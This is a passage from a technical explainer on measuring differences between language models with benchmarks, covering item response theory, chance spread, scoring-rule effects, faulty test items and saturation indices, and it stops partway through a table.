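Several mathematics subjects in MMLU, the 57-subject test, fit this description. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted a separate two-parameter model to each subject, using records from 6,544 model entries on two public leaderboards. Most of these records give the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, rather than whether its answer was right.

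The next table shows the three subjects with the highest mean discrimination and the three with the lowest. Takayama and Shimizu's version of the formula multiplies a by 1.702, a common convention, so their values of a are smaller than the plain formula would give. The last column, calculated from their figures, allows for this and gives the expected gap between two models one standard deviation apart, on an item with the subject's mean discrimination and a difficulty midway between the two models.

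| Subject | Items | Items with zero discrimination | Mean discrimination | Median difficulty | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 5 | 1.93 | −0.94 | 68 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 97 | 1.88 | −0.93 | 66 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 62 | 1.87 | −0.90 | 66 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 58 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 10 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 46 | 0.17 | 2.11 | 7 |
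| High school mathematics | 270 | 121 | 0.16 | 2.33 | 7 |

The mathematics subjects are hard for these models, but difficulty doesn't explain why they separate models weakly. The last column assumes an ideal difficulty in every row, and the expected gap in mathematics is still 10 points or less. In high school mathematics, 45% of the items have no measurable relation to ability. However, each subject has its own ability scale, so one standard deviation in algebra is not the same amount of ability as one in psychology.

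It is less clear why the mathematics items discriminate so poorly. Both leaderboards scored each model's immediate answer, with no room for written working. Stronger and weaker models may therefore both have been close to guessing on problems that need calculation, which would flatten the curve. The fits are also consistent with the items not sharing a single underlying ability. One underlying pattern accounts for only 21% of the variation in the high school mathematics items, compared with 63% in high school government. The models in the data are mostly old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the results might be quite different for current models that reason at length before answering.

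A similar split appears in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers selected because models of the time couldn't reliably answer them. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested models on the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no image, and kept 29 with nearly complete results. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so the researchers dropped those and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428.

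Engineering was the hardest of the eight subject areas, with a median difficulty of 1.65, and had the lowest median discrimination, 0.77. Computer science and AI was among the easiest, with a median difficulty of about 0.10, and had the highest discrimination, 2.63. Although the test was designed to be too hard for models, as a whole it measured most precisely at an ability of −0.35, within the range of most of the 29 models. Its precision dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were, so it separated models in the middle of the field better than those at the top.

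The engineering questions discriminate poorly, but they are still somewhat useful for comparing strong models. About 69% of the information they provide lies above an ability of 0, compared with about 41% for mathematics. But the analysis includes only 18 engineering questions, and 29 models is a very small sample for IRT. Between 14% and 26% of all the discrimination estimates exceeded 5, depending on where the fitting procedure started, and the researchers capped these at 5. The absolute numbers also changed with the starting point, but the same subjects ranked as hardest and easiest, and as most and least discriminating.

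### Chained steps

A small difference between models can become a large one on items that need many correct steps in a row. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, a single error ruins the item, and the steps succeed or fail independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% per step | 95% per step | Gap (points) |
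|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 90.3% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 30.6 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 7.7% | 52.8 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.0% | 13.4 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

The models score 98% and 90% on two-step items, and about 61% and 8% on fifty-step items. The gap peaks at 54 points with about 40 steps, then narrows because both models fail very long items. Length therefore affects the gap much as difficulty does in the IRT table, where the gap is also largest at intermediate values.

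Real agents don't follow this arithmetic closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ as a baseline only, since an agent may notice an error and repair it, and success on one step may depend on what happened before. The paper cites figures for SWE-agent, a system in which a model edits software. With GPT-4, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. These figures alone don't show that failure causes further failure, because difficult edits are more likely both to fail at first and to keep failing.

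*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives better evidence of a causal effect, from an experiment that varied the proportion of errors in a model's record of its own earlier turns and measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, beyond the drop that came from the length of the record. Larger models showed the same effect, but the accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, stayed stable at turn 100 whatever the error rate. Where the effect occurs, it should hurt a weaker model more, because that model makes its first error sooner and then does worse on the steps that follow.

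Researchers still dispute how failure accumulates over longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted data on research-engineering tasks well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which points to a failure rate that falls as a task continues.

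The change makes the largest gap between two models smaller. Hamilton fitted curves of the form S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and s sets the time scale. The exponent κ is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. He estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If the two models in the illustration keep their half-lives but κ is 0.6 instead of 1, the largest gap between them shrinks from 54 points to 35.

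However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that we can't tell from success rates at different task lengths whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a high constant failure rate and half have a low one. At longer lengths, the successes come increasingly from the low-rate half, so the average curve flattens as if the failure rate were falling. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of tasks with different constant rates.

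The experiment on error history shows that steps aren't independent, but not that the number of steps explains why a particular family separates models. To establish that, an evaluator would need to compare versions of the same items with more and fewer steps and see whether the gap between models changed as predicted.

### More than one ability

Difficulty, discrimination and length can change the size of one model's lead but can't reverse it. In the two-parameter formula, a is positive, so a model with a higher θ has a higher chance of success on every item and therefore a higher expected score on every family. Chance can still reverse the order on a small family, but if Model A is reliably better on one family and Model B on another, a single ability scale can't describe both models.

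In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and found large reversals in which model did better from task to task. A small Phi-3 variant and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had almost the same total, with 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, yet on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. The Phi model led 92.0% to 56.0% on a task about adjective order but trailed 21.6% to 55.6% on a task about geometric shapes.

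LSIRM, the latent space item response model, allows for such reversals by placing models and items on a map. In its basic form,

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ + β − d

where θ is the model's overall performance, β is the item's easiness and d is the distance between the model and the item on the map. A model does better on nearby items than its overall performance would suggest. Suppose two models have the same θ, and that θ + β = 2 for all the items in two families. If one model is at distance 1 from the first family and distance 3 from the second, it scores 73% and 27%. If the distances are the other way round for the other model, it scores 27% and 73%. Their averages are equal, and each leads by 46 points on one family.

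A map like this doesn't show what the distances represent. Luo and colleagues found that neighbouring items within a task often had the same correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. These results seem to reflect each model's preference for one answer rather than skill at half of a logic task.

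The researchers therefore added a term to the formula to capture each model's tendency to do better or worse on items with a particular correct answer. When they removed this term's contribution from the scores and left everything else unchanged, the Phi model fell from rank 396 to 814 and the DeepSeek model rose from 344 to 97. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate test, the researchers ranked 17 models by scoring the letter labels of the options. A similar adjustment lowered this ranking's correlation with a ranking based on the text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88.

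In an experiment on that separate test, the researchers kept the prompt unchanged but scored each option's label instead of its text. Items with the same correct answer then clustered more strongly on the map, so part of what looks like a difference in ability comes from the scoring method. But answering tendencies don't explain everything. In a sample of 100 models, after the researchers accounted for each model's performance on every combination of task and correct answer, adding the map still improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten splits they tried. This is better evidence for additional abilities than the striking pairs of models, which the researchers picked as illustrations from about 900,000 possible pairs.

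The same question applies to whole benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles a general ability. The second gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest level of FrontierMath (−0.26).

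Two models with the same score on the first component can therefore have different strengths, with one better at computer use and the other at advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The evidence is thin, because the second component is barely larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is. The analysis covers models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since replaced.

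The labels on a test's families may not match the abilities that models have. Sharma and colleagues found that the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam explained 3.5% of the main variation in how models answered its questions, hardly more than the 3.1% expected if the whole test measured a single ability. Their simulations suggest that they would usually have detected separate subject abilities if those abilities were correlated at 0.8 or less. But the ranking of models varied between subjects more than a single ability predicts. The median correlation between rankings was 0.43, against an expected 0.68, and fewer than 1% of simulated single-ability tests gave a value that low. Some models therefore seem to have modest strengths in particular subjects, although the subjects don't behave like separate skills.

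### Response habits and interface limits

In the electrical-safety test by Yang and colleagues, a weak model tended to answer "unsafe", so most of its losses were in the families where the right answer was "safe". In the geochemistry test, Zhang and colleagues continued the same simulations under two conditions that differed only in how the agent received the simulator's report. GPT-5.2 scored 9.4 points lower when it had to open the report itself.

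The findings on geochemistry, error history and scoring by label come from experiments in which researchers changed one condition and compared the results. The explanation of the electrical-safety scores is an inference from their close match with the scores of a program that ignores the item and answers "unsafe" 80% of the time. Estimates of difficulty, discrimination and the number of abilities also rest on patterns in existing answers, so they can't establish how rewriting a family to be easier, or to need fewer steps, would affect the gap between two models.

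## Is the difference real, or noise and faults in the test?

Models' scores on a family can differ widely even when no model is better at it than the others, so an evaluator who hasn't ruled out chance and faults in the test may end up explaining a difference in ability that doesn't exist. When a family has few scenarios, chance alone can produce large gaps in scores. A scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of how one model wrote it, and an error in the answer key can penalise exactly the models that solved the problem.

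### How much spread luck produces

Suppose five models each have a 70% chance of getting any item in a ten-item family right. They are equally able, but their observed scores vary around 70% with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145

or 14.5 percentage points. The highest of five random draws from a normal curve lies, on average, 2.33 standard deviations above the lowest. The expected spread is therefore 2.33 × 14.5, or about 34 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other family sizes and numbers of models, all with a true score of 70%.

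| Items in the family | 2 models | 5 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 34 | 47 |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | 33 |
| 50 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 400 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the spread in scores due to chance, while comparing more models widens it. These are upper estimates because they treat every answer as independent. The spread is smaller when models tend to fail the same items. For example, if all five models solve the same seven items and fail the other three, the spread is 0.

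Eleven of the 21 scenarios in the geochemistry test by Zhang and colleagues have only ten questions each, so chance alone can spread the agents' scores widely. The five agents in their breakdown also differ in overall ability, which widens the spread. If each agent had its overall success rate in every scenario, the expected spread on ten questions would be about 48 points. The actual average over the eleven scenarios is 53. A spread of 50 or 60 points on one of these scenarios is therefore close to what we would see if the scenarios were interchangeable.

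### Do the geochemistry scenarios differ by more than chance?

Comparing the same two agents in every scenario gives a more precise test. Across the eleven scenarios with ten questions each, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.1 ranges from −1 to 7 questions, with a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 8.6.

If Opus had its overall success rate of 84.5% in every scenario and GPT-5.1 had its 54%, only luck would make Opus's lead vary between scenarios. The number of correct answers out of ten would have a variance of 10p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which is 1.3 for Opus and 2.5 for GPT-5.1. The two counts are independent, so the variance of the lead would be the sum of these, 3.8.

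Luck alone would produce a variance of 8.6 or more only about 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test, so the scenarios seem to differ in how far they separate these two agents. But luck would still be expected to contribute 3.8 of the 8.6, or 44%. The remaining 4.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 questions in the true lead.

The result depends partly on S18. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues appear to have later discarded its questions as defective. Without S18, the variance of Opus's lead over GPT-5.1 falls to 7.7, a value that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The variance of its lead over GPT-5.2 falls from 7.9 to 5.6, which would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

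Luck can affect scores in two ways. The developers might have written ten different questions, and an agent might have answered the same ten differently on another day. Zhang and colleagues measured the second effect by running GPT-5.1 on the whole test four times. It got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the remaining 118, or 59% of the test, right in some runs and wrong in others.

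GPT-5.1's total score stayed between 48.0% and 55.5% because most of the changes cancelled out over 200 questions. Changes cancel out much less over ten questions. Judging by the counts, its score on an average ten-question scenario has a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs.

The instability was also uneven across questions. GPT-5.1's result changed on 47% of the questions where the simulator's report had at most 10,000 characters, but on 74% of those with 20,000 to 50,000. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows a similar pattern in five runs of one mid-range model. Of 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. Its overall quality index varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

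A stable total therefore doesn't guarantee stable family scores. Random variation is also greatest when a model has about a 50% chance of success, which is when an item gives the most information about ability. Families that could separate models well therefore tend to be noisy, and one run isn't enough to distinguish them from families that are merely unstable.

### Why the most discriminative families look weaker on fresh data

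Choosing the families with the widest differences between models also selects for families where luck widened the difference. If five models each have a 70% chance of passing each item, and the benchmark has 21 families of ten items, there is about a 63% chance that at least one family will show a spread of 60 points or more between the highest and lowest scores. If an analyst picks that family as the most discriminative and tests the models on ten new items for it, the expected spread falls to about 34 points.

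Real differences shrink for the same reason, though not all the way. In the comparison between Opus and GPT-5.1, about 56% of the variance between scenarios seems to be real. A reasonable estimate of the true lead on a scenario keeps 56% of its distance from the mean lead:

3.2 + 0.56 × (7 − 3.2) = 5.3

We should therefore expect Opus to lead by about 5 questions instead of 7 on ten new questions like those in S21. For S06, where Opus trailed by 1 question, the same correction gives it an estimated lead of about 1. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The estimates are rough because they rest on eleven scenarios and assume that the true leads follow a normal curve.

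Ranking scenario families by spread makes the problem worse because it selects for luck twice. The spread is already the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest models on each scenario family, and the ranking then picks the families with the largest gaps.

### When the scoring rule or the answer key creates the difference

A larger test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove other sources of false differences. Pall's finance test, IndiaFinBench, has 406 items drawn from 34 official documents, and each model received the relevant passage with the question. Pall published enough detail for readers to trace how the scoring affected the results.

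Pall's twelve models form 66 pairs. If k of them answer an item correctly, the item separates each of those k from each of the 12 − k that got it wrong, so the number of pairs it separates is

D(k) = k(12 − k)

An item that six models get right separates 36 pairs, the most possible. An item that eleven get right still separates 11.

| Models correct, of 12 | Items | Pairs separated by each item |
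|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 |

Of the 148 items that separate no pairs, all twelve models got 143 right and 5 wrong. The 134 items in the last row supply 68.9% of all separations. That row's boundary is somewhat arbitrary, because an item that three models get right separates as many pairs as one that nine get right, but only the second counts towards the 134.

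D(k) measures how much the models disagree on an item, whatever the cause. If all twelve models answered by tossing a coin, the item would separate 33 pairs of models on average, nearly the maximum. An item with a wrong answer key could score just as high by separating weak models that match the error from strong ones that don't. A high D(k) is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but only weak evidence that the item measures ability.

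Numerical reasoning has the widest spread in scores of any task. The last column below gives the spread that chance would produce among twelve equally able models at the task's mean score.

| Task | Items | Mean score | Spread (points) | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 92 | 67.2% | 35.9 | 16 |
| Temporal reasoning | 78 | 77.8% | 28.2 | 15 |
| Regulatory interpretation | 174 | 84.0% | 20.7 | 9 |
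| Contradiction detection | 62 | 91.5% | 19.4 | 12 |

All four spreads are larger than chance alone would produce. Regulatory interpretation has almost twice as many items as numerical reasoning, so it separates the models about as clearly relative to chance.

The contradiction score is misleading for a different reason. These items ask whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "No" for 53 of the 62. A program that always answers "No" would score 85.5%, only 6 points below the mean of 91.5%. Mistral-7B (80.6%) and Gemma 3 4B (79.0%) score lower than that program would.

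However, both models do better than the program that never reads the passages when scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the "Yes" items and the "No" items. Pall reports balanced accuracy of 88.7% for Mistral-7B, 87.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 50.0% for the program. Those figures imply that both models found all nine real contradictions and lost points by reporting 12 or 13 that weren't there. On balanced accuracy, the spread across the twelve models falls from 19.4 points to 11.4.

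Part of the spread in numerical reasoning comes from how the test marks answers. Pall's strict scorer accepts an answer if it matches the reference answer exactly, is close enough in wording, or has the same set of numbers. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest numerical reasoning score, 48.9%, and came tenth overall. Without that model, the spread on the task would be 26.1 points.

Pall then had a small model, phi4-mini, judge whether the answers in the other three tasks were correct in substance. The "Yes" or "No" answers in the contradiction task kept their strict scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth to first. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first to ninth because its score stayed at 89.7% while most other models' scores rose.

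The correlation between the two rankings is −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only twelve models, this doesn't differ significantly from zero (p = 0.39), so the results don't show that one rule reverses the other's order, but they also give no sign that the two rules agree.

An evaluator can't rely on the judge alone to determine whether a difference is real. Pall hand-checked 174 answers on which phi4-mini and a second judge disagreed, and agreed with phi4-mini on 43%. Phi4-mini especially overrated DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which ranked last under strict scoring. It accepted 10 of that model's 14 answers in the hand-checked sample, and Pall rejected 7 of those 10. Changing how much rounding the judge allowed also moved seven of the twelve models by four or more places in the ranking.

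Strict scoring still makes sense for someone whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but the formatting demands are a fault if someone wants to measure arithmetic. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) classes an item as bad if it draws on skills other than those it should measure, and gives format quirks as an example.

### Faulty items

Some items mark correct answers wrong under any reasonable scoring rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs.

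The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

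Faulty tasks lower the maximum score if every model fails them, but they can also create differences between models if only some fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A family with many faulty tasks could therefore produce score differences that reflect the models' training data.

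OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3%. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those passes may have been for incomplete fixes, since one of the faults was tests that accepted them.

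Reviews like these are expensive, so researchers also look for faults in the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on 20,986 items. Their version of item response theory adds a ceiling to each item's curve, the success rate that an arbitrarily strong model would approach. The ceiling should be near 100% if the answer key is correct and near 0% if it is wrong, because stronger models more reliably pick the right answer, which a wrong key marks as incorrect.

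Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve with both ceilings and flagged the 874 items for which the zero ceiling fitted better. GPT-5.4, combining the verdicts of several strong models, judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, and that 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong key. These percentages therefore measure agreement with other models, not with human experts.

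Test errors can easily cluster in one family. Some of the errors found came from a rule that the developers applied to many items at once, and others came from a mistake in an older test that was copied into many variants in later tests. If the items in a family share a template, one mistake in the template can spoil them all.

Even a few faulty items can decide a ranking when the models get nearly everything else right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place among the models compared after reviewers removed the test's invalid questions.

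Truong and colleagues flag an item if models that do well on it tend to do badly on the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged items. The method assumes that the whole test measures one ability, and the researchers point out that it can also flag a sound item that needs a different ability from the others. An entire scenario family could look faulty for this reason.

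Flags also depend on which models supply the answers. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest, collected 20 answers from each on every item, and flagged items where stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of items with one series of Qwen models, 8.9% with a newer Qwen series and 28.1% with a mix of models from different developers. Because the items were the same each time, a flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty, though it is a reason to read the item.

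### Checks before calling a family discriminative

An evaluator should estimate the uncertainty in each family's difference and allow for the number of families examined. On S21, Opus got all ten questions right and GPT-5.1 got three. If the two models were equally able, a difference at least this large would arise about 0.3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With 21 scenarios, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.24%, so this difference narrowly misses it.

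No scenario meets that standard in the comparison between Opus and GPT-5.1, although Opus's overall lead of 61 questions is far too large to be luck. Against GPT-5.2, only S18, the scenario with the apparently defective questions, meets it. The correction is strict, and a test that matched the two agents' answers question by question might detect more. But the data are much stronger evidence that the scenarios differ than of which ones stand out.

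**Resampling by family.** Items from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 items provide less evidence than 200 independent items would. To account for this, an evaluator can draw whole families at random, with repeats, until there are as many families as in the original test, then recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues resampled scenarios this way, weighting each equally, and obtained 95% intervals of 77.3% to 91.5% for Opus and 41.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5.2. Pall grouped items by source document. Of the 66 pairs of models, 36 differed significantly when he resampled single items, but only 29 did when he resampled these groups.

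**Repeated runs.** In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the number of tasks and to the square of the difference. If a family of 50 tasks were equally noisy per task, detecting a 2-point gain on it would take about 90 runs, but a 10-point gain only about 4. Repeated runs can't make up for having too few items. If a family has only ten questions, more runs give a more exact score on those ten, which may still represent the skill badly.

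If a family separates models under one reasonable scoring rule but not another, someone needs to read the disputed answers. When a model does the scoring, its inconsistency adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, reports the results of having a judge score the same recorded attempts three times. The standard deviation was 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another, similar to the 0.70 to 1.21 from rerunning agents from the start. These figures are for the whole test, and scores on a single family would vary more. Scoring twice with the same judge also can't reveal a bias that it shows every time.

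An analyst who picks scenario families using one set of models should measure them with another. The geochemistry table allows a small test of this. Opus led GPT-5.1 by an average of 3.2 questions over all eleven ten-question scenarios, and by 6.3 over the four where its lead was largest (S18, S21, S10 and S09). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are also a strong and a weak agent, and neither was used to choose those four scenarios. Sonnet led GPT-5.2 by an average of 3.0 questions on the four, the same as its average over all eleven.

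Only S09 kept a large lead, of 6 questions. On S21 the lead fell from 7 questions to 1, because GPT-5.2 got nine of the ten right. Eleven scenarios are too few to rule out that some of them separate strong agents from weak ones in general. But the differences that exceed chance in this table may largely reflect the strengths of particular agents. If so, no list of the scenarios that best separate models would hold for the next pair.

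## How can an evaluator tell that a family is saturated?

Similar scores are as easy to misread as different ones. Five models may score alike on a family because they can all do the task, because they all fail it, or because the family has too few items to separate them. The most developed measure of saturation, an index that Akhtar and colleagues designed for whole benchmarks, measures how close the top scores are to each other. But it can't show whether the models all succeed or all fail, and it works poorly on tests as small as most families.

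### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near its ceiling, the highest score that seems attainable. If the top scores are that close together but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

Scores may bunch at a low level because current models share a weakness, but this stagnation can end if a new kind of model pulls ahead. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in the slides for their conference talk. On a saturated benchmark, by contrast, a better model has almost no room to score higher.

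Human performance isn't the ceiling in this definition, because researchers often measure it badly or not at all, and models can exceed it while still differing from one another. The ceiling can also be below 100%. OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a model that hasn't memorised the answers may be unable to score much above 84%.

### How the saturation index works

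The index needs only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. The first step is a standard error for each score:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n^α)

With α = 1, this is the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats 1,000 items as about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With α = 1, the largest would have standard errors so small that they would almost never count as saturated.

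The next steps combine the two standard errors, divide the gap between the scores by the result, and convert the ratio R into an index S between 0 and 1:

SE(gap) = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. The researchers sort S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

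Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 92%. The table shows the result for three values of α.

| α | Items counted | SE of the gap (points) | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 31.6 | 6.2 | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

The same scores can therefore indicate strong saturation or almost none, depending on a setting that has no single correct value. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the setting matters for their 60 benchmarks. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Changing it from 0.5 to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88 and kept 23.3% in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five also moved more than half of the benchmarks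 to another bin.

The bins also don't match the usual test of whether two scores differ. That test requires R to be at least 1.96, which corresponds to an S of 0.02, so the top models would count as indistinguishable even in most of the "low" bin. Humanity's Last Exam falls in that part of the bin, with an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22, but the researchers say it retains strong discriminative power.

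Setting α to 1 doesn't fix the bins. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems that could easily be luck. With the default α, S is 0.92, but with α = 1 it would be 0.14, which falls in the low bin. In the worked case, the default α puts the benchmark in the high bin, although five equally able models would produce a gap that wide only about 5% of the time.

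The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks by how closely their top scores cluster, as long as the settings stay fixed. It is a poor way to judge any single benchmark, and an ordinary significance test is better for checking whether two particular models differ.

### Why a high index doesn't mean success

The definition of saturation has two conditions, but S measures only the first. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, however low its score. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%. The researchers list this as very high saturation in their table but call it stagnation in their text. S would be 1 whether all the models scored 0% or all scored 100%.

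Readers therefore need to see both S and the top score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plots both for coding, mathematics, question-answering and writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks and two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum.

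Majumdar suggests that models plateau on writing because good writing depends partly on taste, so the prompt doesn't determine a right answer. That is plausible, but similar scores can't establish it. The standard error in the index suits tests that mark each item right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from a judge need a different estimate.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 benchmarks from the evaluation reports of major AI developers, keeping those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. All 60 are text-only. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. With the default settings, 29 of the 60 had an S of 0.7 or more, including 14 at 0.9 or more. Raising α lowers S for a given set of scores, so a higher α could reduce these counts but not increase them.

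Size and age were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the recorded properties. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula for S. With the scores from the worked case, S would be 0.93 for a benchmark of 100 items and 0.48 for one of 10,000.

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. If it is real, developers may have tuned their models to familiar tests, or older tests may have been written for weaker models. Evaluators can't separate these explanations using a single snapshot of leaderboards.

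The researchers detected no benefit from keeping test questions private, and wrote in their slides that private test sets have "no protective effect". But only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, the difference in rates wouldn't have been statistically significant (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test).

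Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. But benchmark age differed significantly by type of author, with crowdsourced benchmarks the oldest on average, and the researchers conclude only that expert design may help. Writing items from templates, as is often done within a family, made no significant difference to saturation (p = 0.10), though only 14 benchmarks used templates.

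### Applying the index to a family

The study covers whole benchmarks, but the same formula works on any group of items. The geochemistry test by Zhang and colleagues has results by scenario for five agents. The next table applies the default index to four of the test's 21 scenarios.

| Scenario | Items | Best agent | Fifth agent | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
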